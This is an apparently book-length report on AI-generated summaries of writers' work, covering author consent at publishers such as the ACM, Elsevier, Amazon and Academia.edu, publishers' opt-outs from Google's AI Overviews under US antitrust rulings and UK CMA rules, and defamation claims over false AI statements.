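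Grok's unscreened answers can also end up in notes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human-written notes linked to Grok as a source, compared with 0.4% of the AI-written ones. If a volunteer asks Grok about Keane's traffic figure and pastes the answer into a note, raters see a machine's claim labeled as human-written, though they can still vote it down. X's review procedure for authors covers notes but not Grok's replies. If Grok gets her figure wrong in a reply, Keane's simplest recourse is to post a correction, though Grok's operator has already been taken to court in Hamburg over one of its false statements.

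## Are authors asked before their publisher adds AI text?

In most of the disputes that have become public, the publisher or platform didn't ask authors before adding AI text beside their work, and they found it after it had gone online. The publisher or platform relied on an agreement they had made for another purpose, or didn't explain what permission it had. Journalists at Politico did better because their union had negotiated a contract with rules about AI and took the company to arbitration for breaking them.

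### Where permission comes from

A newspaper's right to use Ruth Keane's column depends on the terms she wrote it under. If she is on the staff, the paper normally owns the copyright under American law, because writing the column is her job. If she freelances, she may have transferred the copyright to the paper, or kept it and granted a license that lets the paper use the column only in certain ways. If she posts the column on a website herself, the site gets its permission from the terms of service she accepted when she opened her account. Academic authors usually sign a transfer or a license before a journal publishes their work.

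None of these agreements shows that Keane approved an AI summary. When she agreed to publication, she had read the column and knew what would appear under her name. She couldn't have read the summary because it didn't exist yet, and the paper may replace it whenever it changes its software. If the paper owns the copyright, it may well be free to post a summary without asking her, but that doesn't mean she endorses it.

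Publishing contracts are starting to mention AI. Writer Beware (2025), a blog that warns authors about bad practices in publishing, reports that literary agents and publishers broadly treat generative AI as a separate right reserved to the author. So far they have mainly tried to stop companies from training models on books without permission, but a ban on training might not prevent a summary. Amazon told the Authors Guild that its Kindle chatbot uses a book's text only as a prompt, without keeping it or training the model on it. If so, the chatbot could answer questions about a book without anyone breaking a clause that bans only training.

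Publishers also added text without authors' approval before they had AI to write it. In 2024, the philosophy news site Daily Nous accused Wiley of using AI-written abstracts, then apologized. According to the correction in its post *Publishers Using AI-Written Abstracts of Your Work*, Wiley's staff had written them because the contributors' own abstracts hadn't arrived. A philosopher whose chapter gets a bad abstract has much the same complaint whether a person or a machine wrote it. But Wiley said its staff did this very rarely, and had done it in 2021 for a couple of reference works, while software can do it for a whole library.

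### The ACM's summaries

The ACM added AI summaries to its digital library in mid-December 2025, while it was opening its papers to everyone and launching Premium, a paid tier with extra features. University of Latvia Library's *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts* describes summaries of up to 100 words in search results and up to 400 words on article pages, for almost everything the ACM had published in the past five years. The longer summaries pushed authors' abstracts behind a tab and could be twice as long as the abstracts, which usually have about 200 words.

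A post about this by Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, spread widely on social media. Another user, wilbowma, had checked several summaries and reported that all of them contained "subtle inaccuracies" that could easily mislead even experts. That user gave no examples, and a handful of summaries can't show how common the errors were. The user also urged authors to check the summaries of their own papers, which the ACM could have asked them to do before publishing the summaries.

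The ACM asked for corrections after it had added the AI summaries. On an information page quoted by wilbowma, it said it had designed the tools "in consultation with a diverse group of Digital Library stakeholders" and regularly audited the summaries for errors. Anyone who found a mistake could click a feedback button, but an author who had never heard of the summaries wouldn't have known to check them.

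Some computer scientists also objected that the ACM had apparently summarized papers published under no-derivatives licenses, which let anyone share a paper but not distribute an adapted version. That would break the license only if a summary legally counts as an adaptation, which is disputed. Such a license also covers what the public may do, while a publisher usually has its own agreement with the author that may allow more. Still, an author who picks a no-derivatives license has made it fairly clear that she doesn't want other people to distribute their own versions of her paper.

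The ACM soon went back to showing the abstracts first. It also labeled each summary as AI-generated and added the date it was produced. In May, Michael Nelson, who sits on the library's board, wrote in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* (2026) that nobody told the board the summaries would appear by default, and that he can't recall any member suggesting it. He calls the default "a terrible idea" and guesses that someone at the ACM, or an engineer at its contractor Atypon, may just have made a mistake.

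Wayne Graves, the library's director, and Jack Davidson, who chairs its board, gave the society's reasons in its magazine, Communications of the ACM (2026). The summaries use less technical language than abstracts, and the ACM hoped they would help people find papers, decide which were relevant and read them in full. Graves and Davidson report that many users, though they don't say how many, found the summaries useful, while others worried about accuracy or saw no need for a second abstract. In response, the ACM added disclaimers and ways to send feedback, and refined how it generates the summaries. Its president also set up a task force to develop principles for using AI. Graves and Davidson don't mention that the summaries had displaced the abstracts, a change that Nelson says people uniformly condemned.

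Graves and Davidson also describe workshops with librarians, authors and users, and a working group that reviewed early versions of the two tiers. This was real consultation, but asking some authors about a product is different from asking each author about the summary of her paper. A workshop might have improved the page layout, but it couldn't have caught a wrong number in one summary out of thousands.

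The complaints changed how the ACM displays AI summaries, but it went on making them. In March 2026, Heckel (2026), in *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers*, announced that his company had become the library's default supplier. If checking a summary takes five minutes, checking 300,000 takes

300,000 × 5 / 60 = 25,000 hours,

or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. The ACM would probably never pay for that. Spread among the authors, though, it comes to five minutes a paper, and the authors already know what their papers say.

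### Three measurements or 51

Madison Williams-Hoffman, the researcher whose method Elsevier's software misstated, could have checked its text in five minutes. She was a doctoral student, and the paper, published in September 2024, was her first as lead author in a peer-reviewed journal. It was about radioactive particles left by British atomic tests in the 1950s in the Montebello Islands, off Western Australia. According to Times Higher Education, her team collected 11 samples from the seabed, divided ten of them into 50 smaller batches, and analyzed the eleventh as a control, for a total of 51 measurements. The AI-generated Q&A that she found below her abstract in March 2025 gave the number as three. The software had apparently confused her study with earlier research that she cited.

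The magazine asked Elsevier why nobody had checked the Q&A and why it hadn't told her about it. A spokeswoman replied that Elsevier regularly tests generative AI "with human oversight" and had removed the Q&As when this "short-lived test" ended. She added that Elsevier had clearly marked them as AI-generated, invited users to rate them, and linked to the sources so people could verify the answers.

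That reply leaves the checking to readers, but the readers who needed the Q&A were those who hadn't read the paper's methods, and they had no reason to doubt the number three. The human oversight, whatever it involved, didn't include the author, who would certainly have spotted the mistake.

A colleague of hers who studies bushfires found similar errors in an AI summary of one of his papers. He wrote to the journal's editorial department, which never answered, and he said the summary was wrong for as long as it was online. He also wondered why journals ask authors to write abstracts if they will have AI summarize the paper anyway. We can't tell from two cases how often this happens, but neither author had a dependable way to get a mistake fixed.

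### Books that answer questions

Amazon didn't give publishers a choice about "Ask this Book" either. A spokesperson, Ale Iraheta, told the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch that the feature is "always on" so that readers get a consistent experience. Most of the agents and publishing executives the newsletter contacted didn't know the feature had gone live, and some had never heard of it, so they were unlikely to have warned their authors.

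Amazon was once more accommodating. When it gave the Kindle a text-to-speech feature in 2009, publishers and authors protested that it violated their audio rights. Amazon insisted that the feature was legal but soon let rightsholders turn it off for any title, saying many would be more comfortable "in the driver's seat". It could do the same with the chatbot without conceding that it needs a license. The chatbot would then work for some Kindle books and not others. Amazon says it wants to avoid that inconsistency, but readers could probably cope with it.

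Even if rightsholders could choose whether to allow AI text, authors might not get a say, because a publisher often controls the electronic rights to a book. A novelist who hated the idea of a chatbot explaining her ending might find that her publisher had left the feature on.

Amazon changed the feature in the weeks after its launch. At first the chatbot would discuss the whole book. After complaints about spoilers, it seemed to draw only on pages the reader had already reached, and it often replied that it didn't have the information. This should reduce the risk that it misinterprets the book as a whole, but a chatbot limited to the first half may misinterpret a character whose motives become clear in the second.

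The Authors Guild wants Amazon to ask permission and pay. It argues that a book with a chatbot is a new kind of product, like an annotated edition, and that most publishing contracts and retail agreements don't cover it. It has also been helping AI companies and publishers develop licensed versions that authors can join for extra income. Semafor's *Pushback from authors' groups over AI 'book clubs'* (2026) reports that the audio company ElevenLabs also lets people discuss a book with a bot and calls this "a personal book club". The Guild has a good case that Amazon's free feature could undercut the market for licensed versions. But payment doesn't make the explanations accurate, so a novelist who is paid can still be misrepresented.

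### A podcast the author could refuse but not correct

Academia.edu, a commercial site where researchers share papers, gives authors some choice. In June 2025, it emailed Bonnie Shucha, who directs the law library at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to say it had made a podcast from one of her articles. She could decide whether it appeared on her profile, and she agreed to show it because she follows such tools for work.

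Her review, WisBlawg's *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works* (2025), found that the podcast missed most of the article's major themes. She had recommended that law professors share their work on social media, and the podcast added an example that wasn't in her article: posting drafts on "oh, you know, Academia.edu—a little plug there". UW–Madison Libraries' *'Chronicle of Higher Ed' recounts Law Library director's challenges with AI* (2026) reports her reaction: "You're putting words into my mouth." The narrator introduced himself as Richard Price, Academia.edu's chief executive, and listeners weren't told that the voice was AI-generated.

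Shucha then gave the same article to NotebookLM, a Google tool, which covered all the major themes. The poor podcast was therefore at least partly due to the particular software used, and an author who could choose the tool might have been happy with the result.

She later received a comic strip based on another of her articles, with misspellings and cut-off captions that she couldn't fix. WisBlawg noted that, as of February 2026, Academia.edu was working on a feature to let authors revise such material but hadn't released it. Authors who can't revise the material must either accept its flaws or give up the publicity.

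In September 2025, members noticed a new clause in the company's terms of service that let it use their names, voices, photographs and likenesses "in any manner", including in advertising, under a license they could never revoke. Another clause let it use AI to adapt the papers they uploaded. Some members deleted their accounts. Price then announced that the company had removed the references to voice and likeness. He said that members could revoke the new license, that it covered only the display of profile information to other members, and that the company had never intended to sell anyone's likeness or voice.

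His announcement, quoted in Daily Nous' *What Will Academia.edu Do with Its New Rights to Your Name* (2025), covered personal information but not the clause about AI adaptations. Members can switch off AI content in their account settings. But Caleb Ward, a former member, pointed out in a comment on the article that this hides the material without changing the terms that let the company make it.

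In December, the company emailed members about terms covering AI features such as podcasts (Academia.edu's *Updated Terms of Use and Privacy Policy* (2025)). Douglas Farrow, another member, complained that he couldn't reach his own pages without accepting them: "That is not consent, but coercion." He was free to leave the website, so "coercion" is a strong word, but someone who has kept papers there for years has a lot to lose by refusing. Clicking "accept" is therefore weak evidence that he wants a podcast.

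### What a union contract can do

Bloomberg started putting AI summaries on its news articles in January 2025. Communications of the ACM's *Bloomberg's Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections* reports that Bloomberg had to add notices to several articles saying their summaries were wrong. Bloomberg justified the summaries by saying that they save readers time and that its specialists evaluate them to improve the model. A correction notice at least lets readers know that the reporter didn't make the mistake, whereas Elsevier deleted its Q&A without telling the author.

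Politico journalists' first union contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would substantially affect their job duties or could lead to layoffs. If the company uses AI for newsgathering, it must follow its own ethical standards and provide human oversight.

Politico's union filed grievances in August 2024 over two AI products. Live Summaries generated running coverage of events such as that year's Democratic National Convention. Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to journalists' bylined work. On November 26, 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of both products had broken its contract with the union.

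NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) summarizes the arbitrator's findings. Politico had published the summaries prominently on its homepage, outside its normal editing system, and left factual errors uncorrected. The reports contained "glaring errors" and misinterpretations, and no editor had reviewed them. The arbitrator wrote that AI is "the clear winner" if the goal is speed and accuracy can be sacrificed, but that AI as Politico had used it couldn't yet match human work if accuracy and accountability are the baseline.

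That account comes from the winning side, but Politico didn't contest the result. Its chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and promised that Politico would not be "left behind" on AI. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) prints their statement in full. After months of negotiation over the remedy, the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, as NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced in 2026.

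This is a much better result than any of the other authors got, although the ruling took 15 months, and by then subscribers had long been reading the reports. The contract also protects jobs more directly than it protects authorship. In *Politico, E&E News union gear up for AI fight* (Roush, 2025), the union's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, describes the duty to give notice as applying to technology that will "materially and substantively" affect members' duties. Suppose Keane's newspaper had the same clause and added a summary to her column. If the summary misstated her argument but left everyone's work unchanged, the paper could argue that it owed no notice. An answer comes from the union's lawyer, Amos Laor, who argues that journalists need their reputation and their readers' trust to do their jobs, so ethical standards are part of their labor rights.

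The notice also goes to the union rather than to each writer, and the union can then bargain but has no veto. A reporter who dislikes AI summaries could find that her colleagues had accepted them in exchange for something else.

Other unions have asked for review by an editor instead. Journalists at the publisher Ziff Davis reached a tentative contract in 2024 under which human editors must direct and review anything generative AI produces. According to Nieman Lab, the contract doesn't restrict what editors may use AI for, so they could use it to write whole articles. Review could work better for authors than notice, because someone has to read the summary before the public does, though a hurried editor may miss an error that the author would catch.

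Either kind of contract binds only the employer. Ziff Davis owns PCMag, but its agreement with its journalists couldn't have stopped Google from putting a false headline on PCMag's drone story. Publishers have to use separate technical settings and negotiations with search engines. Union contracts also usually exclude freelancers, so Keane might have no protection in a newsroom where staff writers are well protected.

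### Opt-in, opt-out and notice

Under an opt-in rule, the operator needs the author's consent before it publishes AI text about a work. Under an opt-out rule, it can publish unless the author refuses. Under a notice-only rule, it must tell the author but doesn't need her consent.

Opt-in, opt-out and notice-only rules differ most in what happens when an author doesn't reply. Suppose a library wants to summarize 1,000 papers and tries to contact every author. It gets permission for 150 papers, refusals for 50 and no answer for 600. For the other 200, the authors have died or can't be found. With opt-in, the library publishes 150 summaries. With opt-out, it publishes 950. With notice alone, it publishes all 1,000, though authors have at least had a chance to look at 800 of them.

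Opt-in protects authors best, but readers could lose summaries that would have helped them. Nelson thinks authors judge AI summaries of their own papers unusually harshly because they know the material better than anyone and see writing abstracts as their job. Few of them mind if software extracts their keywords or translates their work. He suspects the same people would welcome summaries of papers in fields they don't know.

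Nelson, a computer scientist, tried this on bioRxiv, a site for biology papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. Some papers there offer AI summaries on request, written for different kinds of reader. He chose a paper on proteins and found its 88-word general summary far easier to follow than the 219-word abstract. But when he asked himself whether the summary was any good, he could only answer "I guess so", because he knew nothing about the subject. Favorable reactions from readers, such as those the ACM reported, are weak evidence of accuracy for the same reason.

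An opt-out helps only authors who know about the feature. A setting deep in an account menu, or a clause in new terms of service, gives them little notice. An email containing the summary would be better, and Williams-Hoffman could have judged hers at a glance. For a paper with several authors, the publisher could write to the corresponding author, who already handles questions about the paper.

Notifying authors also works better if they can change the text. Nelson proposed letting authors edit the ACM's summaries like a wiki, perhaps only after logging in. Some would surely use this to praise their own work, so a library would need to keep a public record of changes. Self-praise seems a smaller problem than leaving a known error online for weeks.

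None of this helps with authors who can't be reached. The Journal of the ACM began in 1954, and Nelson admits that neither opt-in nor opt-out properly handles the library's old papers. Opt-in would leave many of them without summaries forever, while opt-out would treat a dead author's silence as agreement. The five-year limit that the Latvian library described avoids most of this problem because recent authors are easier to find, but it also excludes papers whose dated vocabulary makes them hard for newcomers to read.

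For those papers, a library could show the author's abstract first, if there is one, and produce a summary only when a reader asks. The main risk is that an error in a summary of a 1954 paper could go unnoticed for years, because the person most likely to object is gone. A specialist could check the summary in the author's place. Nobody will do that for a whole archive, but a library knows which old papers people still read and could start with those.

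## Can publishers keep their work out of search summaries?

Publishers can keep their pages out of Google's AI Overviews, but for two years every way to do this also made the pages harder to find, or less inviting, in ordinary search results. In June 2026, Google introduced a switch that it says has no such side effect, and the UK's competition regulator made such a control compulsory. Two American newspaper companies had asked a federal court for much the same thing but lost in March.

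### What each control blocks

The oldest control is robots.txt, a text file on a website that tells crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, what they may fetch. If Ruth Keane's newspaper wanted nothing to do with Google Search, its file would need two lines:

`User-agent: Googlebot`
`Disallow: /`

Googlebot is Google's search crawler, and the slash stands for the whole site. The file can't stop a crawler that ignores these instructions, but Google obeys them. Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary results and AI Overviews, so the two lines shut the newspaper out of both. At most, Google may list a page's bare address if other sites link to it.

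Google-Extended is another name that a site can list in robots.txt, to tell Google not to use its pages in certain AI products outside Search, such as the Gemini chatbot. It covers training, in which a model learns from the text, and grounding, in which a model receives the text while answering a question. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* notes that this control already works worldwide. But AI Overviews are part of Search, so a newspaper that blocks Google-Extended can still have its columns summarized there.

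The newspaper can keep a page's text out of Google's AI Overviews by adding a tag called nosnippet to the page's code, but the tag also removes the extract under the ordinary link. Keane's column would then appear in the results as a headline with no text beneath it, next to rivals that each have a couple of lines to attract readers.

Related tags let a site limit the length of an extract or hide chosen passages, which could make a summary worse. If the newspaper hid the paragraph about buses to give people a reason to click, Google would have only the proposal to close the street. An Overview could then leave out Keane's condition even if the software made no mistake.

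TechYes' *Google search ai overviews uk cma publisher opt out* (2026) describes the newest control, a switch in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners. The switch covers AI Overviews, including those in Discover, and AI Mode. A site that opts out entirely gets no visits from these features, but Google says it won't use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search.

| Control | Keeps text out of AI Overviews? | Effect on ordinary results |
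|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Yes | Page disappears or shrinks to a bare address |
| Blocking Google-Extended | No | None |
| nosnippet | Yes | Link stays but loses its extract |
| Search Console switch | Yes | None, according to Google |

Other search engines, such as Bing, also honor nosnippet, but the rest of these controls affect only Google. Other AI companies have their own crawlers, and the newspaper has to refuse each of them separately.

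### The cost of refusing alone

Even a switch with no effect on ranking may not be worth using, because one newspaper's refusal doesn't make the Overview go away. Suppose ten newspapers report the council's vote on Market Street, and each would get 1,000 visits from Google if there were no Overview. The Overview cuts that to 700, but its links send 50 visits to each paper it cites. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

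- A paper that stays in gets 700 + 50 = 750 visits.
- A paper that opts out alone gets 700, because Google writes the Overview from the other nine.
- If all ten opt out and Google has nothing left to summarize, each gets 1,000.

All ten papers would gain if they refused together, but the first to refuse would lose 50 visits. They also can't safely agree to refuse together, because competitors who organize a boycott may break antitrust law.

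A paper with an exclusive investigation is in a stronger position, because Google can't get the same facts elsewhere. Nobody else has made Keane's argument, but if her paper withdraws the column, Google can still summarize what other people wrote about it.

### The American lawsuits

Chegg, an education technology company, sued Google in February 2025. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and The Hollywood Reporter, followed in September. Both cases went to Amit Mehta, the federal judge in Washington who had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search.

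The companies accused Google of using that monopoly to get content for AI answers without paying. Their central claim was reciprocal dealing, which the Columbia Journalism Review explains as requiring customers to provide something in return for a service. Publishers need to appear in Google's results, so under this theory Google could require them to supply articles for AI Overviews in exchange.

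Penske told the court that publishers had long let search engines copy their pages in return for readers. Its February 2026 brief, covered in PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*, also accused Google of illegally maintaining its monopoly and of tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Penske complained that Google-Extended, the opt-out for Google's other AI products, did not help because Google kept training its search AI on the work of publishers who had opted out.

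Whitford (2025) reports in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* that Google responded that neither company had alleged even a basic agreement with it. According to Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*, Google also called its conduct a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms. American law generally lets a company, even a dominant one, decide whom it does business with and how.

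Before deciding those cases, Mehta ruled on an older one from two much smaller publishers. The Helena World Chronicle is a local newspaper company in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers runs 22 news sites from Mississippi. They wanted damages and court-ordered changes, including a right to refuse AI Overviews without dropping in the search results and a requirement that Google get publishers' consent before training on their work. Mehta dismissed the suit, *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al*, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia on March 20, 2026.

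At that stage of a case, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so Mehta didn't decide whether Google really demotes publishers who refuse. His main objection was that the newspapers were harmed outside the market Google monopolizes. That market is search engines, where weak competition directly hurts people who search and companies that run rival engines. The newspapers had lost profits and license fees as news publishers, and Mehta considered that harm too indirect.

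The newspapers had also called themselves customers who buy search traffic with their articles. Mehta found no facts to support this. He wrote that Google generally crawls the web without paying, and that news sites allow it because they hope for visitors. He also pointed out that the complaint described publishers as "unwitting suppliers", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had agreed to a trade.

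The publishers' claim about online news was the weakest. They put Google's share of that market at 66% by counting every visit to Google and YouTube, including visits to watch old music videos. Judge Mehta called this inference "utterly fanciful".

The tying claim failed because the newspapers had described a single exchange of articles for traffic rather than the purchase of two products. Mehta added that AI Overviews are part of Google Search. If they were a separate product, every other kind of result on the page could be one too.

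According to Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation*, Lim thinks the Helena ruling depended on how the newspapers had pleaded their case and wasn't a decisive defeat for Penske. MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026) reports that in May, Chegg and Penske told the court that their claims differed from Helena's "in outcome-determinative ways".

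On September 30, 2026, Judge Mehta dismissed both Chegg's and Penske's antitrust suits over Google's AI Overviews, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The companies had shown only that they expected Google to send them traffic if they made their content available for free. Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement" and that this was simply how search engines work (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Over Google's AI Search Summaries Dismissed*).

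The distinction matters because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a claim under it fails without an agreement. Suppose Keane's newspaper lets a café pin her columns to the wall because customers often go on to buy the paper. If the café starts handing out its own digest and sales fall, the newspaper has lost sales that it was counting on but that the café never promised.

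Mehta's reasoning fits how Google and most websites deal with each other, since they don't discuss terms, but it doesn't make the publishers' choice any freer. The Helena newspapers alleged that Google supplies 95% of the visits news sites get from search engines, and a company in that position can set terms without anyone's agreement.

The other claims failed for different reasons. According to a Japanese report, *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), the companies hadn't shown that the supposedly tied products were separate, and their attempted monopolization claim relied on a vaguely defined market. Mehta didn't examine the state-law claims.

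The judge wrote that the court was not "unsympathetic" to publishers. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, reports that he thought Congress or regulators might be better suited to address the problem than antitrust law. The ruling does not settle the separate question of whether the summaries infringe copyright.

Both decisions were open to appeal. After the Helena ruling, Bagley, a publisher on the losing side, said his group might appeal once its lawyers had reviewed the decision. The Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now* says he runs three papers with two part-time staff and some freelancers, while also teaching history and serving as athletic director at a community college. He may be less able than Penske to afford years of litigation.

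### Britain imposes an opt-out

British regulators can set rules for a dominant company without proving that it broke the law or made an agreement with anyone. A 2024 act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designate a company as having "strategic market status" and then impose proportionate rules on its conduct. The CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, proposed rules in January 2026 and imposed them on June 3 in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

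Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI Overviews and AI Mode, and from its AI services outside Search. It may not respond by ranking those pages lower or displaying them differently in ordinary results. Publishers must be able to opt out by page or by directory, so a newspaper could withhold its opinion section but leave its weather forecasts available.

The opt-out also covers fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model. The CMA's draft left this out, and publishers warned that Google could use fine-tuning to get around their refusal to allow grounding. Many also wanted separate controls for training, grounding and fine-tuning, and several wanted to be able to refuse AI Overviews but stay in AI Mode. The CMA hadn't seen a convincing case for more granular controls than it already required.

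The nine-month timetable in V2 Radio's *Google Search given nine months to implement UK conduct requirement* puts the deadline in early March 2027. PPC Land reports that Google told the CMA it would need the full nine months to build page-level controls. So the British opt-out exists, but in December 2026 a newspaper that wants to withhold just one column may still have to use nosnippet and lose the extract under its link.

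The CMA didn't order Google to pay anyone. It expects the opt-out to improve publishers' bargaining position, and says it will work on further measures, if needed, to ensure "a fair exchange of value". Page-level control should help, because a publisher can hold back its most valuable reporting and negotiate over that. But a publisher whose work Google can easily replace still has little bargaining power. The title of the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* suggests cautious approval.

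### The European complaints

The European Union has moved more slowly than Britain. In June 2025, the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission that its members couldn't refuse AI Overviews without disappearing from Google's search results. It asked for interim measures to restrain Google while the Commission considered the complaint.

The Commission opened a formal investigation that December. It is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting them refuse that use and still appear in Search. EU law sets no deadline for such investigations. If the Commission finds a violation, it can order Google to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

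Publishers may have a better chance under EU law than they had before Mehta. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, even when it acts alone, and gives unfair trading conditions as an example. A publisher relying on it wouldn't need to prove that an expectation of traffic was really an agreement, but would still have to show that Google's terms are unfair. Google would presumably reply that it sends publishers many visitors for free.

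In 2026, a federation of nearly 300 French newspapers took its own complaint to France's competition authority. OECD's *French Newspapers File Complaint Against Google Over AI-Generated Summaries* describes the allegation that Google's summaries take traffic and revenue from the newspapers' sites without authorization or compensation. (The OECD's description is itself an AI-generated summary.)

The French authority dealt with a similar complaint in March 2024, when it fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments about negotiating with news publishers. It found, among other things, that Google had used publishers' work for its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, without telling them. It also found that until Google created Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers couldn't refuse this use without affecting their place in other Google services. That decision doesn't settle the new case, but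 the authority has already treated the lack of a usable opt-out as serious.

### What a writer gets out of it

A writer with her own website may be able to opt out herself. The CMA uses "publisher" for anyone who makes content available on the web, so the British opt-out would cover Keane's blog if she had one.

A newspaper decides whether search summaries can use the columns on its website, and a columnist may want the opposite of what it chooses. The CMA's rules bind Google and don't require a newspaper to consult its writers. Page-level controls will at least remove the practical excuse for not asking, since a newspaper could withhold one columnist's work without affecting anyone else's.

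An opt-out also can't correct an inaccurate summary. If an Overview leaves out the condition about the buses, the newspaper can withdraw the column, but it can't make Google put the condition back. An opt-out therefore works best for a writer who objects to any summary of her work, and poorly for one who would be happy with an accurate summary.

The British rules on attribution may do more for accuracy. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach it, partly so that they can check the AI answer. This could help a reader discover that Keane did mention buses. However, an Overview can name her, link to her column and still get her argument wrong. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation wanted a special complaints procedure for attribution, but the CMA saw no convincing case for one "at this stage". That may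 be the most disappointing part of the decision for an individual writer, because it was the only proposal that might have helped her get a particular mistake fixed.

Google must also give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in its AI features. According to TechYes, the new Search Console reports show which pages appear in AI responses and in which countries. A newspaper could pass this on to its columnists, who would then know to look for summaries of their work. But they wouldn't learn from this what an Overview said about a column, and the wording may have changed by the time they look.

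Any money will go to publishers first. Abu-Fadel mentions a Google pilot that pays publishers when their content contributes significantly to some AI answers. Whether Keane receives a share depends on her contract, and a freelancer who kept her copyright has a better claim than a staff writer. Writers have a stake in these disputes even if none of the payments reach them directly, because a local paper that loses too much search traffic may stop commissioning columns.

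## When is a false AI summary defamation?

An AI summary that falsely attributes a disgraceful view to an author can be defamation, but American law requires her to prove that the operator was at fault, which is difficult when nobody at the company saw the summary before it appeared. German courts can order an operator to stop making a false claim without finding it at fault, and a German court gave Google such an order in May 2026. A summary that merely gets an author's argument wrong is seldom defamation, because readers rarely think less of someone for holding an ordinary opinion.

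### Two false summaries of one column

Suppose Google produces two different AI Overviews of Ruth Keane's column:

> Ruth Keane argues that the city should close Market Street to cars at weekends and leave the bus service as it is.

> Ruth Keane argues that disabled people have no business on Market Street.

To win an American defamation case over either of them, Keane would have to show that it is a false statement of fact about her, that somebody else received it, that Google was at fault, and that it harmed her.

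Keane's column is opinion, but both summaries make factual claims about what she wrote, which anyone can check by reading the column. Operators reply that people don't take AI text as fact. OpenAI won with that argument, among others, in a Georgia court in May 2025 (*Walters v. OpenAI*). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) recounts that the journalist had received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before and had seen several warnings about errors. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't provide what he wanted. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the accusation as fact. Someone who types Keane's name into Google has had none of those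 warnings, so the decision may not help Google much.

Proving that the summaries are false should be easy if Keane has copies. Google rewrites its Overviews often, so she should save the whole page, with the date and her search. It wouldn't help Google to show that it copied the remark about disabled people from a blogger who invented it, because the claim would still be false.

Both summaries name her, but a name doesn't always show whom a statement is about. In 2023, technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million after its Bing search engine confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so it never ruled on whether the mix-up was defamatory.

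The next element is publication, which requires only that the statement reach someone other than its victim. Unlike a newspaper column, an AI answer may reach only one person. If Keane asks a chatbot about herself and nobody else sees the remark about disabled people, she has no claim.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 false statements by its AI tools, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused on July 24 to dismiss the case. As part of his evidence that other people had seen such statements, Starbuck cited an answer from Google's own AI, which gave the number of users it had misinformed about him as 2,843,917. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe the AI about this but disbelieve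 it about everything else. Adams accepted the figure for the time being because a Delaware plaintiff at this stage needs only a claim that could possibly succeed.

Google has the stronger argument on that point. A chatbot that invents criminal records can also invent usage statistics, and nothing suggests that it had looked any up. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the law professor Eugene Volokh called the AI's supposed admissions "red herrings". Starbuck's better evidence is that two people approached him about statements they got from Google's AI. But he hasn't named them, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that this would probably be a problem later.

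### Fault without a speaker

If a reporter writes that Keane despises disabled people, a court can ask what the reporter knew and how carefully they checked. No one at Google wrote the Overview, so American law looks for fault in the people behind the software. Adams explains that when the defendant is an institution, the victim must show that the individuals responsible for the publication had the required state of mind.

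A private person suing for defamation has to show that the defendant was careless. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system that it knew would produce false statements. According to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a report by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the judge rejected this argument because it would create strict liability, under which the company would have to pay for every false statement however careful it had been. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, had stressed the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them.

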